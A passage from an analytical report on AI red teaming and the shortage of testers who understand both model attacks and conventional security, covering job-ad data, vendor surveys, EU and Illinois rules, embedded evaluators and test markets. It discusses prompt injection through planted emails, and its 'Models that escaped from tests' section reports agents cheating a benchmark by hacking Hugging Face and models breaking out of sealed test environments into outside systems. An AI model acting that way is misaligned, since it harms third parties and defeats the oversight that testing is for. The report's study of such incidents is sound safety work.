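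Part of this contrast may come from how the reviewers sorted the papers. They probably classified papers about attacking language models as AI papers, whoever wrote them, which would leave few AI attacks among the cyber papers. The cyber literature is also older, and much of it presumably describes systems that had no AI component.

Papers are also a poor guide to practice, since academics have to publish and commercial testers often have to keep their findings confidential. Microsoft's testers found the outdated video program while examining an AI product, so at least one AI red team looks at conventional software. SpecterOps, which comes from conventional security, tests corporate chatbots. The review suggests that the two groups rarely learn from each other's publications, but it is weaker evidence that no team does both kinds of work.

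### Whether to merge the two kinds of red team

Sinha and colleagues want the profession to treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest route, whether through a model or a server, so a team that tests only one isn't imitating an attacker. Cyber red teams have absorbed new technology before, including the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices.

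Merging would also give AI testers institutions that took decades to build. Conventional testers agree on written rules of engagement that set a test's scope, protect the testers legally and specify who will be told about the findings. They share well-maintained tool collections, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas many AI testing tools are unmaintained research code. Sinha and colleagues describe a case of poor coordination in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

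The opposing view is that AI flaws differ in kind from software flaws and need their own institutions. Its supporters have proposed separate centres for coordinating reports of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties with different rules. Some fear that applying an older field's habits to a fast-changing subject would impose the wrong structure on it. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and software systems differ in kind, attackers will combine flaws from both. They add that individually safe components can be unsafe together, and that good controls can make a system secure even if its parts are not.

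That reply is convincing about testing. In the email case, a team that tested only the model or only the account's permissions would have misjudged the danger. The reply is less convincing about the institutions that receive reports. In Piao and colleagues' study, most of the vendor policies that mentioned jailbreaks did not accept reports of them. If reports of AI flaws went into the existing queue, vendors would probably reject many of them too.

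Sinha and colleagues accept that the old rules need changing. They propose longer periods before publication, and reports that explain how to limit the damage when no patch is possible. With those changes, the practical difference between a merged institution and a separate one is fairly small.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a red team that also includes policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field in which the system will work. It agrees that AI testers have ignored decades of security experience, but argues that both professions start too late because they attack systems that already exist. A red team should question a project from its conception to its retirement. Such a team might have asked, when the email assistant was being designed, why a tool that writes summaries needed to open files.

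The wider team is most useful for harms that neither kind of security specialist is trained to judge. A security tester can get a model to give advice on a virus but may not be able to tell whether the advice would work. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues advise cyber red teams to consult virologists, chemists and psychologists. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* acknowledges that a larger team is harder to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically.

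None of these proposals is based on a direct comparison. Someone could give the same AI product to a merged team, two separate teams and a multidisciplinary team, with equal time and money, and count the serious flaws each found. Until someone does, the case for merging rests mainly on examples in which the harm required both kinds of flaw.

### One expert or a mixed team

Everyone in this dispute wants both kinds of knowledge applied to the same system. A company could put two specialists on the same test instead of relying on one person who has both, but whether that works depends on how well they communicate.

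Suppose the testers of the email assistant can foresee the theft only if they find the model's weakness, find the account's excess permissions and realise that an attacker could combine the two. Two specialists who each have a 90% chance of finding the flaw in their own subject find both flaws 81% of the time. A single tester who knows both subjects less deeply has a 70% chance of finding each flaw and finds both 49% of the time, but always sees the connection. The specialists do better only if they see the connection in more than about 60% of the cases where they find both flaws (0.49 ÷ 0.81).

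The figures are invented, but they show why the isolation Mink and colleagues describe matters. Specialists who have never worked on a project together could easily connect the two flaws less than 60% of the time, and hiring better specialists would help only a little. Even if each had a 99% chance of finding their own flaw, they would still have to connect the two half the time to match the single tester.

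Companies can improve communication without training everyone in both subjects. Microsoft responded to Code Red by having security experts work alongside programmers. Kumar and colleagues report that the number of known vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. They are Microsoft employees describing their own company's programme, and much else changed between those products, so the pairing may explain only part of the drop.

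A shared vocabulary helps too. Conventional security teams widely use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to add attacks on machine learning to it, so that analysts could see both kinds in one place. By 2022, Bieringer and colleagues note, MITRE hosted a companion catalogue called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix on the code-sharing site GitHub. A conventional analyst can learn from such a catalogue that poisoning exists and what it is called, but not whether a particular model is vulnerable to it.

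Large companies such as Microsoft and Google can afford mixed teams, and their published findings include both kinds of flaw. The findings don't show whether the same tester found both kinds or colleagues pooled their results, so they are evidence that an organisation can cover both threat models, but not that a single employee can.

Four of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with fewer than ten employees. A company that small can't staff a red team with several specialists, so it needs either one tester who knows enough about both subjects or an outside firm that can supply a team.

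The size of the shortage therefore depends on how companies organise the work. If every tester had to know both threat models, a company with ten testers would need ten such people. If the team needs only someone who can recognise when a colleague's minor finding completes an attack, one or two might be enough.

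## How large the shortage is

Employers widely report that they can't find testers who know both threat models. Signs of a shortage could include empty posts, rising pay, searches that take longer, and companies running AI systems that no qualified person has tested. Researchers have measured some of these signs for security staff in general, but very little for people who can attack a model.

### Vacancies, pay and long searches

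ISC2, a professional body that certifies security workers, used to estimate how many more of them the world needed, but it published no such estimate from its 2025 survey of more than 16,000 professionals (ISC2, 2025). MeriTalk reports that ISC2 dropped the number because respondents thought a lack of skills mattered more than a shortage of staff. A count of vacancies would also have missed part of the problem, since a company that doesn't know it needs a model tester won't advertise for one.

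The median advertised salary for US security jobs that ask for AI skills is 14.9% above the median for all US security jobs, according to the AI Workforce Consortium in Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). The consortium is a group of eleven companies that includes Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed. The figure covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show that pay is rising. Some of the premium may also reflect seniority, if employers ask for AI skills more often in their better-paid jobs.

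The best figures on how long hiring takes come from SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a survey of 947 people, mostly security managers. The headline figure is that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer, but that percentage includes employers who have never hired at that level. The last column of the table excludes those employers.

| Level | Hardest level to recruit | Search takes six months or longer |
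|---|---|---|
| Entry (0–2 years' experience) | 4% | 11% |
| Junior (2–5 years) | 6% | 22% |
| Mid-level (5–10 years) | 23% | 36% |
| Senior (10–15 years) | 22% | 62% |
| Expert (over 15 years) | 27% | 68% |

The other 18% found every level equally hard. These figures cover all security posts, and a long search can be due to a slow employer as well as a lack of candidates. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, one of the report's case studies, spends three to four months on selection alone.

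Untested systems would be the most direct sign of a shortage, but they are also the hardest to survey, because a company that has never heard of attacks on models can't say whether anyone has tested for them. Only one of the 21 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed tested for attacks before release, though that may reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of testers.

### Counting advertisements

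In *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, a CSET study, Martinez and Musser (2020) counted job advertisements that asked for both AI and security skills. They used data from Burning Glass Technologies, which collected advertisements from more than 45,000 websites and recorded the skills each advertisement mentioned. They classed an advertisement as an AI job if it mentioned at least one skill from groups such as machine learning and data science, and as a security job if it mentioned at least one from groups such as network security and firewall software.

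The first results included many irrelevant jobs, so Martinez and Musser removed five career areas. One was healthcare, where they suspected that privacy rules led employers to mention information security in ordinary nursing job postings.

In 2019 about 34,000 US job advertisements asked for both AI and security skills, roughly 5% of the security advertisements and 10% of the AI ones. Martinez and Musser say the number had grown by about 2,700% from "a few hundred" in 2010, but that growth rate implies a starting figure of about 1,200.

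Most of these posts looked like data-science jobs with some security attached. To check this, Martinez and Musser compared how often each job title occurred in the three sets. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the numbers of advertisements with title *i* in two sets, their similarity is:

Σ *A*ᵢ*B*ᵢ ÷ (√Σ *A*ᵢ² × √Σ *B*ᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the sets have no titles in common and 1 if they contain the same titles in the same proportions. The advertisements that listed both skills scored 0.89 against AI jobs and 0.67 against security jobs. Some of this similarity arises because those advertisements belong to all three sets, but they are too small a share of either larger set to explain much of it.

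Employers may list a skill without requiring it, and the data did not show whether anyone filled the posts. The method also misses companies that hire a separate specialist for each subject.

For its newer count, the consortium searched security job advertisements for AI keywords. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 28.5% of security job advertisements in the G7 countries listed AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The 5% for 2019 is not a fair baseline because Martinez and Musser used a different method and covered only the United States.

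Security advertisements overall grew by 9.5% over the same year. Together, these figures imply that the number listing AI skills rose about 2.2-fold, while the number without them fell by about 9%. Employers may therefore have added AI to the descriptions of many jobs they would have advertised anyway.

### Who pays for the surveys

Surveys are a direct way to learn what employers lack, but most of the sponsors sell a remedy. The table gives each sponsor's business and one result on AI skills. The ISC2 result comes from Infosecurity Magazine, Fortinet's from a New Statesman article centered on an interview with a Fortinet director, and Barracuda's from Help Net Security's *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*. The articles on Fortinet and Barracuda give no sample sizes.

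| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, with its certification arm GIAC (2026) | Training and certifications | 947 people, 56% of them in North America | 34% had created or filled a post for an AI security specialist |
| ISC2 (2025) | Certifications | Over 16,000 security professionals | 41% named AI as the most pressing skill need |
| Cisco (2026) | Network and security products, training | 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets | 49% said experience with AI agents was among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates |
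| Fortinet (2026) | Security products | Organisations worldwide | 60% said their biggest recruitment challenge was finding security staff with AI expertise |
| Barracuda (2026) | Security products | – | AI-related risks were the most common skills gap |

The sponsors have specific interests. SANS sells a course on penetration testing of AI systems, and ISC2 announced in July 2026 that it was developing an AI certification.

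SANS also asked which was the greater challenge, a skills gap in the current team or an inability to hire enough people, and 60% chose the skills gap while 40% chose hiring. SANS benefits from that answer because it sells courses that employers can buy to close a skills gap. The result may still be correct, and ISC2's respondents said something similar, but ISC2 has the same commercial interest.

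The gap is smaller than the headline suggests. Among SANS's respondents, 19% reported no skills gap, 33% reported a minor one, and only 13% said their teams lacked more than 30% of the skills they required.

### Using AI or securing it

The main flaw in these figures is that they combine two different skills. A security analyst who uses a language model to sort alerts needs AI skills, and so does a tester who tries to make that model leak files. Both jobs can count towards the 28.5%, even though the analyst may know nothing about poisoning or prompt injection.

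The consortium's own job profiles suggest that most of the demand is for people who use AI. The consortium lists 13 new skills for analysts in security operations centres, where staff watch for and investigate attacks. The skills include supervising AI agents and checking their output, but only one, recognising and responding to prompt injection, explicitly concerns an attack on a model.

Its profile of an "AI forensics expert" describes someone who investigates AI systems that have failed or that an attacker has tampered with. The evidence for this new role is 197 advertisements for forensics jobs that asked for AI skills, but an analyst who uses AI to search a seized laptop could meet that requirement without ever examining a model.

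The vendors' surveys have the same problem. Fortinet's "AI expertise" probably mostly means expertise with AI-powered security products, which more than 90% of its respondents were using or trying out. Barracuda's "AI-related risks" could mean attacks on AI systems or ordinary attacks that criminals carry out with AI.

ISC2 did separate the two when it asked which AI skills security professionals need. Of the respondents, 42% chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, 35% chose defending AI models from attack, and 31% chose securing AI that companies connect to their cloud services and devices. People in the field therefore see a nontrivial need for the second skill, securing AI. But the survey measured which skills they consider important, and an employer can value a skill without having a job for it.

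SANS found that 23% of respondents' organisations had created or filled a post for an AI red-team specialist. That seems high, since 42% of respondents worked in security teams of ten people or fewer. Some of these specialists probably have other duties. The 23% also includes both new vacancies and successful hires, so it can't show whether employers are finding the people they want.

In the consortium's data, 27% of security advertisements that involved AI agents asked for AI red-teaming. The consortium gives no count of those advertisements, but a rough upper limit is 8% of all security advertisements, which assumes that all of the 28.5% that asked for AI skills involved agents. The true share is likely to be much lower. "AI red-teaming" is also ambiguous, because some employers may want a person who uses AI to attack ordinary networks.

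Demand for people who can secure AI may well grow. In Cisco's survey, 53% of security leaders chose securing complex, autonomous AI systems as the top entry-level skill for 2030. The analyst Jon Oltsik predicted at the Black Hat conference in August that organisations would need AI penetration testers to test their agents (Villamil, 2026, *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA*). These forecasts don't measure today's shortage.

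### Too few candidates or too little money

Companies may struggle to find the right people because few exist, or because employers won't pay for them or train them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge* reports that 30% of ISC2's respondents blamed a lack of talent and 29% a lack of budget. SANS asked for the single main obstacle to closing skills gaps. Budget came first with 36%, followed by time with 21%, and only 17% chose a lack of qualified candidates.

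Layoffs seem to contradict the idea that security workers are scarce. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skills shortages, yet 36% reported budget cuts and 24% layoffs. Barracuda found that 56% of respondents' organisations had made AI-linked cuts. Jeff Combs, a recruitment consultant, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had seen a "staggering" number of security professionals lose their jobs in three years because of AI. Many told him their employers were cutting payroll to fund AI investments.

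But a company can lay off analysts who sort alerts and still be unable to find anyone who can test a model. So although the layoffs are good evidence against a general shortage of security staff, they are only weak evidence against a shortage of model testers. They also suggest that some employers are laying off people they could have retrained.

Complaints about budgets are hard to interpret, because a shortage of skilled people raises their pay. Suppose 100 companies each want one tester who knows both threat models, and only 40 such testers exist. Pay rises until 60 companies drop out. In a survey, those 60 would say they couldn't afford the skills they needed, as 29% of ISC2's respondents did. Giving them more money would raise pay and change which companies had testers, but there would still be only 40 testers until more people learned the work.

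Training is therefore a better test of whether employers are to blame. In *Preparing Tomorrow's Workforce* (2026), a webinar run by the US standards agency NIST, the consultant Will Markow estimated that employers save more than $10,000 for each emerging security skill they teach their staff instead of hiring someone who has it. If that is right, a tight budget should be a reason to train more. But 60% of SANS's respondents cited lack of time as an obstacle to training, and 54% cited lack of budget. A team that can barely keep up with its work can't easily spare someone for a course, even a cheap one. Employers may also worry that a rival will hire the people they train.

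Cisco asked the 8,000 security leaders in its survey to choose up to three areas for investment over the next two years, and 36% chose AI-powered defence while 25% chose people. ISC2's members instead asked for more money for professional development and for security training for colleagues in other fields, both remedies that ISC2 favours.

A lack of time and money explains the skills gap in general security work better than a lack of candidates does, but this explanation is less convincing for model testers. Interviews with practitioners suggest that few people in either field have learned the other, so even an employer with a generous budget may find few candidates.

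### Whether junior posts are disappearing

A third explanation is that employers want experienced people but no longer train them. Junior analysts have traditionally learned how systems behave by sorting alerts and writing reports, and AI can now do much of that work. In an ISC2 survey published in July 2026, 56% of security professionals said AI had somewhat or significantly reduced the need for entry-level posts in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which gives no sample size.

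The advertisement figures support this view less strongly than they first appear to. In the six months to March 2026, security advertisements with a senior title grew by 65.0% compared with a year earlier, while those with a junior title grew by 5.9%. But senior titles made up only 6.7% of all advertisements and junior titles 0.7%. Advertisements as a whole grew by 9.5%, so the remaining 92.6% must have grown by roughly 5.5% to 7%. Junior posts therefore kept pace with most of the market, after shrinking by 0.6% in the previous half-year. The consortium notes that employers choose titles partly as marketing, so some of the senior growth may come from relabelling jobs.

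SANS's evidence of cuts is also unclear. It reports that 32% of respondents saw reductions among security analysts, but its chart gives the same figure for roles in which AI is changing the mix of tasks. According to SC Media, SANS speakers said the reductions could include hiring freezes and merged roles. Barracuda found that AI-linked cuts were split evenly between entry-level and higher-level posts.

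Even a steep fall in junior hiring could not explain why senior people are scarce now, because someone with 10 to 15 years' experience entered the field between about 2011 and 2016, long before language models could sort alerts. If companies hire fewer juniors today, the resulting shortage of senior people will come in the 2030s.

The demand for long experience could still make model testers harder to find today. Attacks on language models became prominent only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so nobody has ten years' practice at them. An employer that insists on ten years in security mostly selects for knowledge of the conventional threat model, and may turn away someone with three years' experience, all of it spent attacking models.

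Employers could relax such requirements quickly. Markow estimates that dropping the bachelor's degree requirement enlarges the pool of entry-level security candidates by 61% and saves $16,000. His figures are for security jobs in general, and a degree may matter more for someone who has to understand how a model learns.

How long the shortage lasts will depend on how long the missing skills take to learn. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency runs a 12-month programme for graduates and people changing careers, and an apprenticeship in Washington, DC, combines 15 weeks of technical training with nine months of supervised work. Both prepare people for general security work. If a conventional tester could learn the main attacks on models in a few months, employers could relieve much of the shortage by training their current staff. But if the work requires years of machine-learning research, they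 will have to compete with AI developers for the same people.

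## How the scarcity shapes demand for testers

Some of the demand for testers now comes from laws and public promises, most of them aimed at the few companies that develop the most advanced models. These cover both tests, which attack or measure a model to find out how it behaves, and audits, which check whether a company has followed the law or its own written rules. An auditor can complete an audit without trying to break a model, so a duty to audit creates less demand for people who can attack models than one might expect.

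### A European duty to test

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including through documented adversarial testing. Models with systemic risk are those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the European Commission, only a small number of providers have such models.

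Article 55 leaves open who does the testing, so a provider could use its own staff. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply, also requires signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them enough access, information and time. For most evaluations, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate. Its suggested qualifications for a testing team include a PhD, having developed a widely used test method, or three years' work in a relevant field. If the field is too new for that, experience in a neighbouring one counts.

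A shortage of evaluators weakens the duty. A signatory that searches early and still can't find a qualified outsider may go ahead without one. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories can also skip the outside evaluation if a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

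The Code deals with the two threat models in separate appendices, and a developer could meet both sets of requirements with two teams that never speak to each other. One appendix covers evaluations of the model, including whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. The other mostly covers protecting the model's parameters from theft, and calls for frequent red-teaming of networks and buildings and for bug bounties on systems open to the public. The non-state outside attackers it describes are comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

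The Code does call for both subjects in one team for one risk, cyberattacks. Evaluators must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, so a team that measures whether a model could help with cyberattacks needs people who understand them. But that team studies what the model can do to other systems, which doesn't cover attacks on the model itself, such as one sent in a stranger's email.

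### American duties to audit

Illinois has gone further than any other US state on audits. Its AI safety law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws on advanced models, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

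Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of advanced models, so an accountancy firm with a few specialists might qualify. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to attack a model.

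The Act may still indirectly lead to more testing. Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and to check that its safeguards work. The auditor will look for any outside tests the framework promises, but will have much less to check if the framework is vague.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The theft of one company's files through an email assistant falls far below that threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest developer the Act covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue, so fear of bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

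MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. That is probably long enough to train conventional auditors in what a developer's safety documents should contain, but it is a short time to train someone to judge whether the tests behind those documents were good.

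In September 2026 California passed two laws on outside assessment of AI systems. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to buy an audit, so any demand has to come from other laws or from customers.

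### Models that escaped from tests

Tests of AI agents can also cause harm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the Anthropic breaches to misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

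Misconfiguration is a conventional flaw. To test an agent's hacking skills safely, someone has to build a network from which the agent can reach only the practice machines. They have to block outgoing connections by default, keep real passwords out of the environment, monitor the traffic, and try to break out themselves before running the agent. None of this requires knowing how a model learns. The Anthropic case therefore supports the view that people who test AI agents need conventional isolation skills, or a colleague who has them.

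It is weaker evidence that the testers lacked those skills, because a skilled engineer in a hurry can leave the same gap as someone who never learned to look for it. Anthropic also employs security specialists, so the problem may have been that the people running the evaluations did not involve them, as happened between the data scientists and security teams in Mink and colleagues' interviews.

The OpenAI case also needs an explanation of why the agents tried to cheat. A better seal might have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have tended to break rules for a higher score. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it benefits if developers let evaluators in earlier.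 Its point about timing is still sound, since outsiders who see only the finished model can't examine what happened months before.

The two breaches have also created demand for investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined the Hugging Face attack with another research group, Redwood Research, and is now looking into Anthropic's breaches. Tom's Guide says METR's proposed method includes reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. Such an investigation requires knowledge of both threat models, because investigators have to work out how the model got out of the test environment and why it did so.

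### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording by hiring an auditor who never tests a model.

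Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. One stated aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

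METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR had less freedom earlier in the year, when the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) decided which non-public information it could disclose.

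OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and told CNBC they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

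The promises all depend on the same few organisations. CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that have suddenly become central to a huge industry. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. That may be a lot for groups this small, though it is a tiny part of the security profession.

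In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a developer of Anthropic's size. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience with large systems, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but leave the rest unexamined. John Strand, who owns a penetration-testing company, calls the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Both think the access is valuable, and Krell objects mainly to treating a pilot as a full audit.

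Independence rules make the shortage worse. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy with far more staff than any of the nonprofits. But according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Illinois Act bars an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business would count. A strict rule would exclude many of the large firms that could quickly supply people.

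Funding for the evaluators is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need a viable business model. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, which protects their independence but makes the number of evaluators depend on donors.

These evaluators study what advanced models can do, whether the models deceive their developers and whether the company manages the risks well. Flaws like the one in the email case are not their main concern, but they still need people who understand how models misbehave, so they compete for some of the same candidates as a company that wants someone to attack its assistant.

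### How companies buy tests

A company can employ its own testers or pay outside ones in several ways, and each way of paying rewards something different.

| Way of buying | What the buyer pays for | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Salaries | Testers know the product and can test each new version | Requires steady work and scarce recruits |
| Specialist firm | An agreed period of work | Experienced outsiders | The buyer has to judge the firm |
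| Bug bounty | Each valid finding | No payment for failure | Covers only the flaws the policy accepts |
| Open competition | Prizes | Many people try at once | Ends after a set period |
| Contract or gig workers | Hours or tasks | A large volume of attempts | Workers often start with little expertise |

Large developers combine in-house and outside testers. Microsoft has its own AI red team, and OpenAI has brought in outside organisations to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined deception and offensive hacking, among other things. OpenAI leaves this testing open-ended, so the outside teams choose their own methods. This suits a buyer that wants to find flaws it hasn't thought of, but it requires testers who can design tests as well as run them.

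Open competitions are cheap for the number of people they attract. The one that Nasr and colleagues used offered $20,000 in prizes to more than 500 participants, or less than $40 each on average. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, the same money would buy 100 hours of a specialist's time. The competition probably produces a wider variety of attacks. But the participants attacked a simulation the organisers had built, and few companies could let 500 strangers attack a live system that holds customers' data.

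Bug bounties also shift the risk of failure onto the tester. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for a serious flaw, and a good tester has a 5% chance of finding one in a 40-hour week. The tester earns $500 a week on average, or $12.50 an hour, and most weeks earns nothing. A skilled person who is offered a salaried job will probably take it, which leaves the bounty to hobbyists, people between jobs and the few testers who succeed much more often. Bounties also work poorly for intermittent flaws, since several vendors reject reports of flaws they can't reproduce or fix.

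*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes the testers with the least job security. Outsourcing firms pay contractors by the hour or the task and give them structured guidelines. Gig workers on platforms such as MTurk and Prolific are paid per task, and volunteers are unpaid. Zhang and colleagues compare the work to content moderation, where many people who reviewed disturbing posts were underpaid and poorly supported, and often left.

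Zhang and colleagues note that gig workers can build expertise over time, much as moderators learned to recognise particular kinds of violent material. If the comparison holds, companies are wasting a source of future experts when they replace contractors every few months, because they lose what those workers have learned. Payment per task also gives workers little reason to spend a day on one promising attack when they could try fifty simple ones.

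### Why a good test may not fetch a good price

The company in the email case hires a tester because nobody on its staff knows how to test a model, which also means it can't tell whether the tester did the work well. AI developers mostly don't have this problem.

Suppose there is an even chance that a company's assistant has a flaw that lets 1 in 100 planted messages succeed, and that without the flaw none do. If a careful tester tries 299 messages and none succeed, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 5%. If a careless tester tries 20 and none succeed, the chance is still 45%. Both testers can truthfully report that they found no successful prompt injection.

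In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of ignorance can drive good sellers out of a market. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a bad one, or "lemon", and the buyer doesn't. Suppose a careful test is worth $100,000 to a company and costs the tester $70,000 in time and equipment, while a careless test is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half the testers are careful and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay no more than the average value, $60,000. Careful testers would lose $10,000 on every job, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only careless testers remain, the price falls to $20,000.

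Everyone except the careless testers loses by this. A company would gladly have paid $85,000 for a careful test, and a careful tester would have done one for that price, but the company couldn't tell whether the test it was buying would be careful.

If a share *g* of testers are careful, buyers will pay up to $20,000 + $80,000 × *g*. Careful testers stay only if that is at least $70,000, which it is when at least 62.5% of testers are careful. A shortage of people who know both threat models makes it less likely that enough testers are careful, because firms that can't recruit such people can still offer the service.

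Akerlof also showed that a market with many grades of quality can shrink step by step. Suppose testers' costs are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and each test is worth one and a half times what it costs. Buyers who can't tell the tests apart will pay only the average value, $75,000, so testers with higher costs leave. The average value then falls to about $56,000 and more leave, with each round removing a quarter of the remaining testers. If tests were worth three times their cost, the average value would be $150,000 and nobody would leave. The market is therefore less likely to shrink where a missed flaw would be very expensive, as it would be for a bank or a major AI developer.

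Akerlof's model fits AI testing imperfectly because his sellers know which cars are lemons, whereas a conventional tester who has never heard of prompt injection may sincerely believe that their test was thorough. The price would still fall, because it depends on what buyers know. But some remedies, such as punishing dishonest testers, would do little about honest ones who don't know what they missed.

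It also assumes that the buyer wants a good test. A company that needs a report to satisfy a regulator or a customer may prefer a tester who finds nothing. The Illinois Act forbids developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result, but each developer still chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year.

### Certificates and what they would have to test

A certificate helps the buyer only if careful testers are much more likely to get it than careless ones. In the example with equal numbers of each, suppose an exam passes 90% of careful testers and 30% of careless ones. Then 75% of certificate holders are careful, buyers will pay them up to $80,000, and careful testers can stay in business. If the exam instead passes 60% of careless testers, only 60% of holders are careful, and buyers will pay at most $68,000. That is less than a careful test costs, so careful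 testers still can't stay in business.

Besides the SANS course and ISC2's planned certificate, testers can take a learning path in attacking language models from OffSec, which sells hands-on security training. OffSec says in *The AI Security Skills Gap* (2026) that most penetration testers have little experience with AI systems, so businesses often deploy them without a proper security assessment. It recommends that testers learn to use OWASP's list of language-model flaws and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

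OffSec argues that multiple-choice exams test what candidates remember, and that testers should instead demonstrate their skills. OffSec has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells that kind of assessment. It is probably right, though, because a careless tester can memorise the definition of prompt injection as easily as a careful one, so a memory test is likely to pass too many careless testers.

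A practical exam in attacking models is harder to design than one in conventional hacking. A conventional examiner can set up a machine with a known flaw, and a candidate either gets in or doesn't. A model may obey one candidate's message by luck and refuse another's equally good one. To be fair, the examiner would have to run each candidate's attack many times and grade the success rate. The time limit and difficulty also need trials with real candidates, since none of the students solved the poisoning challenge that Kakkad and colleagues gave them. An exam built around last year's models may also reward tricks that no longer work.

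A good exam would also include ordinary software. A candidate could receive an assistant with access to a mailbox, find that it sometimes obeys text planted by an attacker, and then have to work out which of its permissions would make theft possible. The machine-learning specialist from the email case, who missed the permissions, would pass an exam that covered only the model.

### Public records, planted flaws and registers

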